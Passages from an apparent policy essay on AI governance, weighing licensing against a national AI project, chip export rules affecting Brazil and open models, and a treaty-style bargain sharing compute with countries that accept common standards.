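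The danger of concentrated power depends on which power the group holds. An agency that can only refuse permission for a release, for published reasons and subject to the courts, does not control the model, whereas a government that gathered all its AI companies into one national project would control it completely. Concentrated power is therefore a strong argument against a national project and a much weaker one against licensing, though the unexplained withdrawals of June 2026 suggest that licensing needs more safeguards than it has had.

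Excluded states will also resist. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, but it exempts many deliveries to companies with American headquarters. An American firm's data centre near São Paulo may therefore get chips more easily than a Brazilian university can. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries cannot train advanced models themselves and depend on open ones to have any AI of their own. He warns that people who lose open models will turn to unsupervised sources, and cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden AI tools. The survey is good evidence that bans on useful software fail in offices, but it provides little evidence about whether a state could prevent the publication of a model that can design pathogens.

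The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with resentment partly by offering help with civil nuclear power in exchange for restraint. Amodei suggests a similar bargain, in which a coalition of democracies shares chips and the benefits of AI with countries that accept its standards and denies them to the rest. Either this bargain or subsidised access to monitored computers would give governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's a reason to help enforce rules they did not write. The offer will be most attractive while training a capable model is expensive, and less attractive each year as more countries become able to train their own.
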